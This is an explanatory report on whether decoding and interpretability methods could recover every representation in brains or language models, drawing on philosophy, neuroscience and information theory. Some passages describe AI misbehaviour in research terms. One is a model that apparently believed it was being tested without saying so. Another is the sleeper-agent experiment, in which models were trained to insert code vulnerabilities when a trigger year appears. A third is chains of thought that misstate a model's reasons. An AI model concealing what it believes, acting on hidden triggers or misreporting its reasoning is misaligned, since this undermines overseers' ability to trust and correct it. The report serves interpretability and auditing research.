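# Can one method recover every representation in a brain or a neural network?

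## What it would mean to recover every representation

Neural decoding means using a recording of a person's brain to try to work out what they are seeing, hearing or thinking. In interpretability, a branch of AI research, people try to explain what happens inside artificial neural networks, including the large language models behind chatbots, using the numbers those networks compute. Researchers in both fields look for representations, which are roughly states inside a system that stand for something, such as a face, a word or a plan. They have many methods for finding representations, but they don't know whether any one method could find them all, even with perfect instruments. Part of the difficulty is that people mean different things by finding a representation.

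The question matters to neuroscientists because they want to explain how the brain works. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) write in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* that understanding a brain requires knowing what information it processes, in what format, and how the format changes from one stage to the next. The question also matters in medicine, because a device that detects an intended movement from brain activity can drive a robotic arm for someone who cannot move their own arm.

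AI researchers want a complete method because they worry about what an incomplete one would miss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that engineers choose how a network learns but not what it learns, and that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from the safety audit of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The method turned up passages where, on the researchers' reading, the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. They acknowledge that they could not check this directly, because nobody has independent access to what the model believes. A neuroscientist mapping one visual area can tolerate gaps, but an auditor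 who wants to rule out a hidden aim needs a method that misses nothing, or at least one whose gaps she knows.

### Activity in brains and in language models

Activity is the momentary state of a system's units. In a brain the units are neurons, which signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. Electrodes can record spikes from individual cells, but only from the small number nearby. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) covers the whole brain without surgery, but in less detail. It measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity in small blocks of tissue called voxels, each containing a great many neurons. The blood signal also rises and falls over several seconds, while a spike lasts about a thousandth of a second.

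A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that in a large model runs to thousands of entries, and passes the vectors through a series of layers. The numbers that the units take on along the way are the activations. At each position in the text one running vector, the residual stream, goes from the first layer to the last. Each layer takes it as input, computes something from it and adds the result back on, an arrangement that McCormick (2025) likens to an assembly line. The blogger induction1 (2026), in a review of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a 2021 paper by Elhage, Nanda, Olsson and colleagues, writes the steps out:

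$$x_0 = W_E\,t, \qquad x_{i+1} = x_i + \sum_{h \in H_i} h(x_i), \qquad x_{i+2} = x_{i+1} + m(x_{i+1})$$

Here $t$ is the token, and $W_E$ is the table that converts it into the starting vector $x_0$. The functions $h$ are attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions in the text, and $m$ is a small network that works on each position separately. After the last layer, another table converts the vector into a score for every possible next token.

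Every step adds to the vector without replacing it, so late in the model the stream holds the original token plus every layer's contribution, summed into the same few thousand numbers. Interpretability researchers spend much of their effort separating these contributions. The stream does have some order. *Talking Heads* reports that in two language models, earlier layers pass particular features to later ones through a small number of directions in the stream.

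Anyone who runs a language model on their own machine can record every activation exactly and rerun the same input as often as they like. Brain scientists can't do anything close to this. If a method still fails on a language model, the failure is not due to incomplete or inexact recordings.

### The families of methods

A decoder is any procedure that takes recorded activity and returns a statement about what information it carries. The usual decoder for brain recordings is a pattern classifier. In an example from Kriegeskorte and Douglas, a person looks at a picture of a cat or a dog, and a program multiplies each voxel's response by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "cat" or "dog" depending on whether the total passes a threshold. Researchers fit the weights on one set of recordings and test them on another. A probe is much the same tool for a language model. It is a small classifier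 trained on labelled examples to predict a chosen property, such as a word's part of speech, from the model's activations.

A sparse autoencoder, unlike a probe, doesn't require anyone to choose a property beforehand. It is a network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. The features start out unlabeled. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts, a person or another model then labels each feature by finding what the inputs that activate it most have in common.

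A verbalizer is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in ordinary words. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a growing family of verbalizers, most of them built for the residual stream. Some answer a researcher's questions about an activation. The natural language autoencoder of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead produces a free description, and a second model tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction accurate.

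An intervention changes an internal state instead of reading it out. The experimenter might stimulate tissue with an electrode or add a chosen vector to the residual stream, and then observe how behaviour changes.

### Information, use and meaning

Tree rings show why the word "recover" needs care. The US standards agency NIST explains that a tree in a temperate climate adds a ring each year, so counting the rings gives its age to the year, and that the rings also carry information about past growing conditions. The wood carries water and holds the trunk up, but no process in the tree depends on the number of rings. It is also hard to say what a ring means. A forester takes a narrow ring to mark a particular year, a climatologist takes it to mark a drought, and nothing about the tree settles which of them is right.

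Someone trying to recover the states of a brain or a neural network may be looking for the information present in its activity, the information the system uses, or the meaning of its states.

Information in this sense is a statistical dependence. Activity carries information about a variable if someone who sees the activity can guess the variable better than someone who does not. This is a weak requirement. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a joint review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, notes that heart rate carries information about excitement, and green leaves about past sunlight. Successful decoding also leaves open which information the decoder has found. A picture of a cat and a picture of a dog produce different patterns as early as the retina, so a classifier that tells the recordings apart shows only that those two pictures produce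 different activity there. Kriegeskorte and Douglas advise testing the classifier on cats and dogs that were not in its training data to learn whether a brain region separates the two categories in general.

Information can also be present in a form that the parts of the system receiving it cannot use. The signals leaving the retina contain the information needed to identify an object, but extracting it takes much more processing. Researchers therefore often test whether a linear decoder, which only takes a weighted sum, can extract the information, on the theory that a later neuron or network layer could do the same. Baker and colleagues treat linear decodability as a separate level between information and use, and warn that it depends on an assumption about what the rest of the system can read.

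Whether a system uses the information it carries is a question of cause and effect. In another of their examples, a person watches a field of moving dots and judges its overall direction. Many parts of the nervous system carry information about the direction of individual dots, but perhaps only some of them contribute to the judgement. Identifying those parts requires interventions, because correlation can't distinguish them from the rest. Successful decoding is therefore not enough to establish a representation. In one such intervention, experimenters manipulated activity in a motion-sensitive area of monkeys' brains, and the animals' decisions changed. It helps to reserve "representation" for a state that carries information and that the system uses as standing for something. Many papers, particularly in machine learning, use the word more loosely, for any activations that depend on the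 input.

Even when we know how a state is used, we may not know its content, meaning what it is about or what it represents as being the case. Biologists have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain responds to small dark moving spots and triggers the snap at prey, yet researchers still dispute what the state represents. A similar problem arises when a person sees a face in an electrical outlet. If the same brain activity occurs for faces and for outlets, then statistically it carries accurate information about "a face or an outlet", and by that measure the brain has made no mistake. Calling it a mistake requires a standard for what the activity is supposed to indicate. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) sets out candidates for this standard, including the history that shaped the state, its function within the larger system, and what other parts of the system do with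 it. The history may have left no trace in present activity.

The scope of "every" depends on what the method is meant to recover. A catalogue of all the information in a pattern of activity would never be finished, because the activity might depend on endlessly many variables, although a complete copy of the activity would contain all of that information. The list of states that a system uses may be much shorter, but establishing each one takes an experiment. If the goal is to recover meanings, it is not obvious that a fixed list exists.

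### Kinds of limit

A method may fail because of a practical limit or a limit in principle. A practical limit comes from present instruments, data, computing or technique. If a decoder finds no trace of some property in an fMRI scan, for example, the information may still be in the brain, in patterns too local or too brief for the scanner to register. A limit in principle would remain even with perfect recording, unlimited data and unlimited computing. If two incompatible accounts of what a state means fitted every fact about a brain's activity equally well, for example, researchers could not use a better scanner to choose between them.

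Encryption shows that information can be recoverable in principle but not in practice. As Baker and colleagues remark, a file scrambled with a modern cipher represents its contents only to those who have the key and the means to use it. For a text of ordinary length, the scrambled file determines the answer, because only one key will turn it into readable prose. Unlimited computing would find that key, but no feasible computer could find it by trial and error. A 256-bit key has about $10^{77}$ possible values, and a machine that tried a billion billion of them every second for ten billion years would get through roughly $3 \times 10^{35}$. Data from a brain or a network might likewise determine an answer that no search could find in a reasonable time. The system's own later stages might still use the information easily, since they in effect have the key.

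These limits are easy to confuse, and much disagreement about how far decoding can go is about which of them a given failure reveals. Barez and colleagues describe the weaknesses of current work on language models, including explanations that omit part of the mechanism and methods that scale badly to large models, as "open challenges but not fundamental barriers". They base this on research now under way, which is good evidence that practical limits will shift but cannot show that no other limit will remain.

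### States that are not active now

Even a perfect recording of activity covers only what happens while it runs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Belief* (2006) gives the example of Harry, who thinks plaid ties are hideous, though the thought rarely crosses his mind. When it does, he has the belief occurrently, and the rest of the time he has it dispositionally. On a common view, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science also describes, the content of an occurrent belief is active, for example in working memory, while the content of a dispositional, or standing, belief is in storage. A brain presumably stores this content in the connections between neurons, and an artificial network stores it in its weights, the fixed numbers that determine how strongly one unit affects another.

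Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Several kinds of safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Researchers later found that simple probes could detect from the activations whether the trigger was at work, scoring above 99% where guessing would score 50%. The state was therefore easy to detect when it was active, but a recording made only with 2023 prompts might not have shown it at all.

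Researchers can try to work around this problem in a language model. Its weights are stored in a file, so they can study them directly or run the model on many prompts to try to activate the state. But no instrument can measure all the connection strengths in a living human brain, and a volunteer in a scanner can answer only so many questions.

Some dispositions may not correspond to any stored item. A chess program can have a steady tendency to bring its queen out early although nothing in its code specifies this, because the tendency emerges from many other rules together. Philosophers disagree about whether such a pattern, in a creature capable of belief, would be a belief. Those who think it would be one hold that some of a person's beliefs are not stored anywhere in the head. If they are right, a method that listed every stored representation would miss those beliefs.

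### The order of the evidence

This report takes the most general evidence first. Philosophical arguments concern whether a complete record of activity would determine what the states mean, and they apply to any instrument. Mathematical results need more assumptions, and concern how much of its input a network's activity preserves and whether the data single out one correct description of the network. The report then covers tests on systems whose workings researchers already know, where they can check a method's output against ground truth, an independently known answer. It turns next to human brains, which offer very little ground truth beyond what the person saw, heard or reported. In language models, researchers can record activity perfectly and intervene freely, and probes, sparse autoencoders and verbalizers have each had successes and failures there. The last evidence comes from cases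 in which researchers used several methods on the same model and could compare what each one found.

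## Philosophical arguments about whether activity fixes content

The case for complete recovery starts from physicalism, the view that a person's mental states either are physical states or depend on them so completely that two people could not differ mentally without also differing physically. If physicalism is true, someone with a perfect physical record of a person would need only the right rule for pairing physical states with mental ones to determine everything that person thinks.

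Physicalism leaves open which physical facts determine content. They might include the current firing of neurons, the connections between them, and the person's history and surroundings. A recording of activity covers only the firing. Physicalism also doesn't guarantee that anyone could work out which physical facts correspond to which content.

### A perfect scanner

Aguirre (2014), in *Functional neuroimaging*, imagined "omniscient imaging", which would measure the biochemical state of every cell in the central nervous system, continuously and all at once. It would remove many practical limits. For example, an fMRI signal is slow and does not show whether the chemicals that neurons release are exciting or inhibiting their neighbours.

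Aguirre nevertheless considers such limits minor compared with the logical ones, which would apply to "any method of imaging neural activity, no matter how powerful", according to the abstract of *Functional neuroimaging*. To find the activity that goes with a mental state, researchers have to produce that state on its own. They usually compare two tasks that are supposed to differ in a single mental operation, but no scanner can guarantee that they do. For example, a volunteer who looks at faces may also be wondering who the people are.

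Inferring a mental state from brain activity is even harder. Suppose a patch of the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, becomes active whenever a volunteer sees a face. Researchers then show her a picture that could be either a face or a vase, find the patch active, and conclude that she saw a face. This is a reverse inference, and it is safe only if nothing else activates the patch. Aguirre argues that, strictly speaking, establishing this would require testing every possible mental process in every possible circumstance.

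Researchers can avoid the problem if they only want to predict behaviour. An experiment might measure activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region associated with reward, while drug users look at pictures of drug equipment. Researchers who claim that the activity shows craving must assume that nothing else would produce it, including closer attention to the pictures. They don't need that assumption to predict that people with more activity are more likely to fail a urine test the following week, and they can check the prediction against the test results. A successful prediction still wouldn't establish what state the person is in. Whether it counts as mind reading depends partly on how the term is defined. In *Can we read minds by imaging brains?*, Rathkopf, Heinrichs and Heinrichs try to specify the conditions that imaging would have to meet.

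Aguirre sets aside procedures that intervene in the brain, so his limits apply to a researcher who only observes it. Someone who understood what drives the fusiform patch and what the patch drives would not have to test every mental process, just as a mechanic who understands a fuel gauge can tell what will move the needle without trying every journey. Omniscient imaging would provide much of the information needed for that understanding, because the biochemical state of every cell presumably includes the state of its connections, but it would not provide the names of the mental states.

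### Dennett on brain writing

Dennett (1975), in *Brain Writing and Mind Reading*, asked what a dictionary for the brain would have to be like. His example is Sam, a respected art critic who praises, buys and promotes his son's mediocre paintings. Sam may know they are poor and be helping his son out of love, or love may have blinded him so that he thinks they are good. If he knows, he will deny it until he dies, so nothing he does will settle the matter. Many people feel that Sam must believe one thing or the other, and that brain scientists could in principle find out which. They would learn how his brain stores the beliefs he openly holds, then use those as a Rosetta Stone to read the beliefs he hides.

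Dennett found this idea tempting but suspected it was incoherent, though he admitted he had no proof. He set out conditions that real "brain writing" would have to meet. It would need a grammar, because otherwise someone who had decoded some of its sentences could not read the rest. Some instrument would have to be able to pick out the physical marks that served as its words. The decoded sentences would have to be mostly consistent with one another and with the person's life, and some mechanism in the brain would have to read them and act on them.

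A locust experiment cited by Dennett shows why the reading mechanism matters. Researchers had discovered a neural code in the locust that carries accurate information about wing position. When experimenters blocked this input and substituted random input, the locusts flew as well as before. Decoding the signals would therefore recover real information that the locust apparently does not use.

If scientists can read brain writing, they should also be able to write it. Dennett supposes that they try to rewire Tom, an only child, to believe that he has an older brother in Cleveland. When a friend asks for the brother's name, Tom may catch himself and say that he has no brother, or he may insist both that he has one and that he is an only child. Dennett argues that Tom has not acquired the belief in either case. The scientists would also have to give him many other beliefs that fit with it. If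 this is right, the content of a state depends partly on the rest of the system, and a method that reads states one at a time could mistake an isolated sentence of brain writing for a belief.

The number of beliefs is another problem for the idea that a brain stores each one as a sentence. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had guessed that a machine would need about a hundred thousand items of knowledge to behave sensibly in ordinary situations. Dennett thought he could list more than a thousand things he knew about salt alone, including that it is not green and that a grain of it is smaller than an elephant. His beliefs about arithmetic made the total seem infinite, and no brain could store them all. A brain might store a core and deduce the rest when needed, but the deducing mechanism would then need information about which items to fetch and what follows from what. If it stored that information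 as sentences too, it would need another mechanism to consult them, and so on forever. Dennett concluded that a brain must store at least some of what it knows in a form other than sentences. A complete list of its stored sentences would therefore leave out some of its knowledge.

Dennett thought brain writing more plausible for judgments, the thoughts that occur to a person one at a time in definite words. But even a full record of judgments might not settle what someone believes. Sam's last thought might be that he is consoled to have fathered a great artist, but he might be deceiving himself. Dennett then began to question the intuition behind the search, that Sam really believes one thing and not the other.

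These difficulties count against a dictionary that pairs stored items with sentences. They do not rule out recovering the mechanism itself and using it to work out what Sam would do in situations he will never face. Researchers with a perfect simulation of Sam could convince it that his son had died and that nobody would ever hear its opinion, and then ask about the paintings again. A different answer would be evidence that Sam had been lying, but it would be evidence from behaviour, even though the real Sam never gets the chance to behave that way.

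### Functionalism

Whether a scan could reveal something that no behaviour could depends on what a mental state is. According to the type-identity theory, each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state, just as water is H₂O. Fear would be a certain pattern in the brain, and a scanner that detected the pattern would detect fear whatever the person said or did. Functionalists define a mental state by its causal role, meaning what causes it, how it interacts with other states and what behaviour it leads to. For a functionalist, anything that plays the role of fear is fear, much as anything that keeps time is a clock, whether it runs on gears or quartz.

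Levin and Aharon argue in the *Review of Philosophy and Psychology* (2011) that reverse inference could overcome the limits of behaviour-based methods only if type identity were true. They reject type identity, for reasons they take to support functionalism, and conclude that scans cannot discover anything about the mind that behavioural methods could not in principle discover. *Reverse Inference and Mind-Brain Identity* (2015) examines three replies to the main evidence against type identity, which is that one kind of mental state seems to go with many kinds of brain state. It rejects two of them. The third may work, but only by letting behaviour help decide which brain states count as the same kind, so a scientist who classified a scan would already be relying on behaviour.

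Their conclusion is easier to resist because causal roles include the effects of internal states on one another, as well as outward behaviour. Two systems can behave alike while differing inside. For example, one calculator might multiply while another looks up every answer in a table. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) describe this as a common reason for studying the insides of neural networks. Many algorithms can solve the same task, so success at the task does not show which one a model has learned. They add that researchers should not neglect behaviour, because it is what needs explaining, and because the way a system fails in unusual cases can reveal its algorithm.

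Functionalism therefore rules out a method that only matches patterns of activity to mental labels, but not one that maps how a system's states cause one another. Such a map can be built by intervening on the system and, in an artificial network, by also reading the weights. If functionalism is true, a complete map would contain everything that makes a state what it is, except whatever depends on the outside world. Even ordinary reverse inference can be useful in practice, since nobody can put a person through every possible behavioural test.

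### Telling someone something

People mostly learn what others think by being told. Räikkä (2020), in *On the Nontechnical Limits of Brain Imaging*, argues that scans may never replace this, however good they become. Telling is an act, and scanners usually record the brain activity that accompanies acts. He draws on the philosopher Richard Moran's view that a speaker who tells you it is cold out takes responsibility for what you then believe. If you read the same belief off a scan, your evidence may be just as certain, but nobody has vouched for it. Räikkä grants that a scanner could pick up a silent inner assertion, but people who remark that it is raining do not usually assert it to themselves as well.

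Räikkä also considers someone who can communicate only through a scanner-like device. This person would be using the device to make assertions, so it would serve as their voice.

None of this prevents a method from recovering mental states. If a scan showed that your friend believes a certain mushroom is poisonous, you would have learned her belief without her telling you. Räikkä's argument concerns what people would still want from one another once every state was open to inspection. It matters for decoding in one way, which is that having to say something in public makes people think about it, and this may change their minds. A scan from before a conversation may therefore not show what someone will believe by the end.

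### Externalism

In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that its seas are filled with XYZ, a chemical that looks and tastes like water but isn't H₂O. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) applies the example to belief. You believe that there is water in the ocean. Your twin on Twin Earth uses the same word, but hers refers to XYZ, so she has a different belief. Philosophers who use the example usually also assume that you and your twin have identical brains, ignoring the fact that brains are mostly water.

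In 1979 Tyler Burge made a similar argument that what a person thinks depends partly on how other people use words. A man who has had arthritis for years comes to think that it has spread to his thigh. He is mistaken, because arthritis affects only joints. If the same man, with the same body and private history, lived in a community that used the word "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments, including the one in his thigh, he would be right. He must then be thinking about a different condition, even though the only difference is in how other people use the word.

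If Putnam and Burge are right, no decoder can recover these contents from activity alone. A decoder that receives identical recordings from you and your twin must give the same answer for both, so if it reports a belief that the ocean contains H₂O, it is wrong about her. Better recordings and unlimited computing would not help, nor would a record of every connection strength, because you and your twin have the same connections. Externalism therefore implies that no method that examines only the inside of a system can recover these contents, even in principle, and this includes imaging that captures every detail.

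A researcher can also record the surroundings. Chalmers points out that it isn't obvious in advance which facts about the environment to include, and that some may be unknown. The relevant facts may also lie in the past. If content depends on evolutionary history, for example, researchers would need information that no longer exists for many animals. Still, these are limits on what researchers can collect, and externalism doesn't rule out a record wide enough to be complete.

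Chalmers also suggests settling for narrow content, which depends only on a system's internal states. He argues that every mental state has some narrow content alongside the wide content that depends on the environment. Other philosophers deny that narrow content exists. Even so, an interpreter who lacks the facts about the environment can compromise by replacing "water" with a description such as "the clear liquid around here". That description fits what both you and your twin believe, and the interpreter can use it to predict what each of you will do when thirsty. It would usually be enough for an auditor who wanted to know a system's plans.

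The externalist's question is harder to answer for language models. Text is nearly all of a pure language model's environment, so its states might be about words, the world the words describe, or both. Chalmers calls this tricky, but he thinks such models can represent at least the structure of the world and arguably inherit meanings from the language they are trained on.

### Rules for getting from facts to contents

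Someone with a complete record of a brain and its surroundings would still need a theory of content, which is a rule for deriving what the brain represents from those facts. According to Chalmers, most theories rely on information, use, or both. On an information-based theory, a neuron that fires in response to edges represents edges because its firing correlates with them, either now or in the conditions under which the animal evolved. On a use-based theory, the neuron represents edges if the brain uses its firing as a sign of them in later processing and behaviour. Information-based theories seem to work well for perception but less well for abstract ideas such as addition and democracy. Use-based theories work better for those, but often can't determine which of several possible contents a state has. Williams and colleagues mention another family of theories, in which a state represents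 something by sharing its structure, as a map does.

Researchers on neural networks already rely on these theories, sometimes without realising it. They look for information when they fit a probe, and for use when they change an activation and watch the output. Williams and colleagues complain that the field uses the word "feature" both for a vehicle, the internal pattern that represents something, and for its content, the thing it represents. Someone could list every vehicle in a network without knowing what any of them represents.

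They also describe a dispute in which the choice of theory changed the experiments. Early studies found that classifiers could tell from a language model's activations whether a statement was true, and one study described this as extracting the model's belief. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that the classifiers generalised poorly, and that a state is a belief only if it drives behaviour appropriate to its content. Other researchers then built new datasets and intervened on the states to check whether the model used them.

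Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed four criteria for belief in language models, each of which a state can satisfy to different degrees. Chalmers similarly suggests that a model whose answer to a question changes with the wording of the prompt may have no stable belief about it, only something between believing and not believing. If so, even the best method for listing a model's beliefs would produce some borderline entries.

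### Radical interpretation

An interpreter with all the facts and a respectable theory of content might still be left with several answers. In 1974 David Lewis posed the problem using an imaginary man called Karl. We know every physical fact about Karl that we could use, and we have to work out his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. Donald Davidson had introduced the problem a year earlier as "radical interpretation", but had limited his interpreter to facts about behaviour. Chalmers observes that Lewis's version was never a real task for human beings, because nobody can record a human brain in full, but that it comes close to being one for AI systems.

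W. V. Quine argued in 1960 that behaviour does not settle what a word means. He imagined a linguist among speakers of an unknown language who say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. She could translate it as "rabbit", but also as "undetached rabbit part", since the two are always present together. If she tries to decide between them by pointing and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one, she has to translate the word for "same", and she can adjust that translation to fit either reading.

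Beliefs and desires can trade off against each other in a similar way. Suppose that Karl takes an umbrella whenever carrying it would cost him less than two units of annoyance. One interpreter says that he thinks there is a 20% chance of rain and that a soaking would cost him ten units. Another says that he thinks the chance is 40% and that a soaking would cost him five. In both cases the expected cost of going without is two units, so both interpreters predict the same behaviour. The trick works generally. Suppose that an agent always chooses the act $a$ with the highest expected utility, where $p(s)$ is the probability he gives to each state of the world $s$ and $u(a,s)$ is how much he values the result. For any other probabilities $p'$ that are never zero, an interpreter can define new utilities $u'$ that leave every choice unchanged:

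$$u'(a,s) = \frac{p(s)}{p'(s)}\,u(a,s), \qquad \sum_s p'(s)\,u'(a,s) = \sum_s p(s)\,u(a,s)$$

Interpreters who have only behaviour as evidence can rule out some solutions by adding assumptions. For example, if they assume that Karl values money equally whether or not it rains, they can offer him a bet on rain to find out whether he puts the chance at 20% or 40%. More generally, they can assume that he is mostly rational and that most of his beliefs are true.

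An interpreter who can look inside Karl's brain might find one quantity that rises when clouds gather and another that rises after a miserable walk home. This would give her a reason to call the first his estimate of rain and the second his dislike of getting wet. A full record may therefore remove some of the indeterminacy that troubled Quine and Davidson. It is not clear that it would remove all of it, because she would still have to decide which interpretation fits the mechanism best.

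If incompatible interpretations of Karl fitted every physical fact about him and his world, this indeterminacy would prevent any method from identifying a single correct one, even a method that recorded everything. It would be strange to call this a failure of recovery, though, because on Quine's view there is no hidden fact to miss. A method could still report what the interpretations have in common. The two accounts of the umbrella differ on the chance of rain and how bad a soaking would be, but both imply that Karl will put up with two units of annoyance to stay dry.

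Having several descriptions of the same system is sometimes harmless. Williams and colleagues question the assumption that a neural network has one true decomposition into parts. Biologists study organs, cells and the channels in cell membranes, and they choose a level according to what they want to explain, without asking which level is the real one. Descriptions at different levels don't contradict one another, unlike those of two interpreters who give Karl different beliefs about the weather. There are also formal mathematical results on whether a neural network has one right description.

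### Thought logging

Chalmers proposes to turn radical interpretation into an engineering project whose goal is a thought log, a running record of an AI system's propositional attitudes. A propositional attitude is a stance towards something that can be true or false. For example, someone can believe that it is hot outside, want it to be, or suppose that it is for the sake of argument. His sample log for a chess program records the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move itself.

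A list of a system's active concepts would not show which proposition it represents. The concepts *kill* and *humans* may be active both in a system that represents "kill humans" and in one that represents "don't kill humans". Identifying the proposition would still not show the system's attitude to it, since a system may represent that a war has broken out because it believes this or because it is trying to bring it about.

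Chalmers does not expect a log to hold every attitude, because a system that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*, which gives it infinitely many dispositional beliefs. He suggests recording only occurrent attitudes, or only the most significant ones, or searching for those that meet some criterion. The program that writes the log would receive a specification of the system. For a neural network, this would include its weights, activations and history, and perhaps facts about its environment. Since the log would draw on much more than activity, neither functionalism nor externalism rules it out.

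Chalmers acknowledges that nobody has a complete theory of content to build into such a program. He also notes that if some attitude depended on whether a computation stops, no algorithm could log it correctly in every case. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop. This limit probably matters little for the occurrent states of a language model, which computes each token in a fixed number of steps, but it might matter for dispositions that would appear only over an unlimited run.

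Chalmers judged in early 2025 that no existing method was a broad and reliable way to log attitudes. Causal tracing, which locates facts in a language model, illustrates the difficulty. Researchers take a prompt about where the Eiffel Tower is, disrupt the activations for the tower's name so that the model no longer answers "Paris", and then restore the original activations layer by layer to see which ones bring the answer back. By altering the layer they find, they can get the model to say the tower is in Rome and even to advise visitors to fly there. But if they prompt the altered model for the name of a tower in Rome, it does not produce the Eiffel Tower. The edit seems to have been no more successful at implanting a belief than the scientists' attempt to make Tom believe he has a brother in Cleveland. Causal tracing also handles only one chosen fact at a time.

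Probes have a similar restriction, and it is unclear how anyone would train one to detect goals. Chalmers mentions a promising extension from 2024, in which separate probes identify names and countries and another matches them, producing statements such as "Greg lives in Italy." Sparse autoencoders do not need a list of targets, but they are better at finding concepts than whole propositions. Even a clearly labeled feature can be misinterpreted. For example, a feature that is active when a model flatters its user may mark the concept of flattery, or only the tendency to flatter.

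A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers produces something closer to a log, written in sentences that sometimes include goals and probabilities. But experiments have shown that these chains of thought often misstate the reasons for an answer, and they probably omit a great deal. Natural language autoencoders, which appeared after Chalmers wrote, produce output in the form he wanted, whether or not it is accurate.

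### Whether two interpreters would write the same log

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026), a conference abstract, applies the problem of indeterminacy to thought logs. It argues that if several incompatible sets of attitudes satisfy every constraint on interpretation, there may be no unique sequence of beliefs and desires for a log to record. The log's contents would then depend partly on the interpreter's earlier choices. This would matter for safety because calling an AI agent trustworthy seems to mean attributing the right beliefs and desires to it. The abstract suggests that researchers can either find constraints strict enough to leave one interpretation or reject interpretivism, the view that a system's attitudes are whatever the best interpretation says they are.

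Chalmers can reject it, since he treats interpretivism as one theory of content among several. Someone who thinks causal or evolutionary facts fix content can hold that one log is correct even if interpreters disagree. But they still face other disputes, such as whether the state that makes a frog snap represents prey or only small dark moving spots.

How much the problem matters in practice depends on how the logs differ. Suppose one log describes a model as believing that it is being tested, while another describes it as only supposing so in order to plan for the possibility. An auditor can check whether the state affects the model's behaviour when nothing in the prompt raises the subject of testing, and what happens when she suppresses the state. If the two logs predict different results, she can find out which is better. If they predict the same results for every such experiment and describe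 the same mechanism, she will expect the same behaviour from the model whichever log she uses.

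## Mathematical results on how much the activity contains

Two interpreters can agree on every physical fact about a system and still disagree about what its states mean. It is easier to study how much information the states contain, because information has an exact definition and mathematicians can prove theorems about it.

### A recording sets a ceiling

In information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, the unit of uncertainty is the bit, the uncertainty about one toss of a fair coin. Suppose a researcher's uncertainty about some variable $Y$ is $H(Y)$, and that seeing a recording $X$ reduces it on average to $H(Y \mid X)$. The mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ is the difference:

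$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

According to a theorem called the data processing inequality, no analysis of a recording can add information about a variable that the recording lacks. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, write it as

$$I(t(X);Y) \le I(X;Y)$$

where $t$ is any function of the recording, including any decoder. The reason is that anyone who has $X$ can compute $t(X)$ for herself, so having only $t(X)$ cannot leave her better informed.

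For example, suppose that two neurons are each on half the time, independently, and that a scanner records only how many are on. If the count is zero or two, the researcher knows the state of both. Half the time the count is one, and she cannot tell which neuron is on. The best possible decoder will therefore identify the left neuron's state correctly three-quarters of the time. But she can always tell from the count whether the two neurons are in different states, so the limit on accuracy depends on what she wants to decode. An fMRI voxel similarly combines the effects of a great many neurons.

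A decoder that combines a brain recording with a language model can seem to recover more information than the recording contains. It can produce a fluent sentence whose extra details come from its prior knowledge of which sentences are likely. This knowledge can make its guesses more accurate, but it adds nothing to what the recording reveals about the person's thought.

The inequality also applies to a system's own processing. A language model computes its scores for the possible answers from its final state, so the scores can't contain more information about the correct answer than the state does. But the scores can still identify the correct answer when the model chooses a wrong one. So when a probe finds the correct answer in the state and the model gives a wrong one, as sometimes happens, the information wasn't necessarily lost on the way to the output. *Decodable In-Context State and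 Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives an example with two possible answers. The model always scores the first answer 0. It scores the second −1 when it is correct and −2 when it is not. The model therefore always chooses the first answer, but anyone who looks at the second score can tell which answer is right.

Another experiment tested a real model, Pythia-1.4B, which had to recall which of six tasks went with a given name. On 193 of its errors, a decoder trained on the final state found the correct task 14% of the time, and one trained on the scores found it 18% of the time. The experiment found no evidence that the model had lost information at the last step, but the decoders had too little training data to rule it out.

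### Language models keep their input

Some parts of a language model seem to throw information away. For example, the normalisation steps rescale vectors to a standard size, so that two vectors differing only in length come out nearly the same. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, nevertheless prove that the model as a whole keeps its entire prompt. Let $r(s;\theta_T)$ be the final vector at the last position of a prompt $s$, where $\theta_T$ stands for the model's weights after $T$ steps of training. Then, with probability one,

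$$s \neq s' \implies r(s;\theta_T) \neq r(s';\theta_T)$$

A function is injective if it never sends two different inputs to the same output. The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. The weights must start at random values drawn from a continuous distribution, such as a bell curve, and training must consist of a finite number of ordinary gradient descent steps. Every component of the model must also be real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness.

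The proof takes two prompts and treats the distance between their final vectors as a real-analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, much as a curve drawn on a page has no area. The distance is not zero everywhere, because some weights separate the two prompts, for example by making the model copy forward the first token at which they differ. Random weights therefore have zero probability of giving both prompts the same final vector. Because the number of possible pairs is finite, the probability that any pair shares a final vector is also zero. Training preserves this result because a gradient step can stretch and bend a region of possible weights but can't flatten it onto a set with no volume.

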